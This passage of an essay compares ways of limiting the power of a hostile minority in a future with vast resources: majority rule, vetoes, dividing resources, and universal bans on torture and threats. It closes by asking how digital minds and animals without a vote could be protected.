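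Under majority rule, a hostile group with 5 percent of the vote decides the result if everyone else splits 48 to 47. Either side might then offer the group a harmful law in return for its votes, and the other side could outbid that offer only if enough of its own voters cared about the victims. Majorities can also do harm without a hostile group, by forbidding things that matter a great deal to a few people and little to everyone else. Most rich countries, for example, forbid psychedelic drugs, which some people might consider a source of some of the best experiences available.

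Vetoes protect well against new harms, since the intended victims can refuse. But they can also keep existing harms in place. If the minority were already starving or in prison, the hostile 5 percent could veto its rescue, or refuse to agree to anything else until they got their way. Giving each of eight billion people a veto would be unworkable. Limiting vetoes to groups above 10 percent of the population would exclude the hostile group, but probably the minority too. Allowing people to veto only harm to themselves would avoid much of this, though they would still argue about what counts as harm.

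Dividing the resources gives hostile people the least power over everyone else but the most over anyone within their reach. If the economy grew to 1,000 times its present size, a 5 percent share would be 50 times today's world economy. Strong defences could keep the targeted minority safe elsewhere, but the hostile group might have children or create digital minds to punish instead. Yudkowsky also objected that people who start by making decisions together can later agree to divide everything, but once each person has complete control of a share, nobody can change the rules for everyone.

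The most promising arrangement is probably to divide most resources and have everyone enforce a few universal rules, including bans on torture and threats. The hostile 5 percent would keep their wealth but could not use it to torture anyone. This is close to Harsanyi's idea, except that it forbids certain acts, so an AI wouldn't have to judge people's motives. Enforcing the bans would require inspections of private territory and computers, and a government with that much access could become dangerous.

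The rules would also have to protect beings who have no vote, no territory and nothing to trade. Chickens can't organise or strike, and people might design digital minds that never complain, however badly their owners treat them. Their protection would depend entirely on how many voters cared about them and whether those voters knew what was happening to them.
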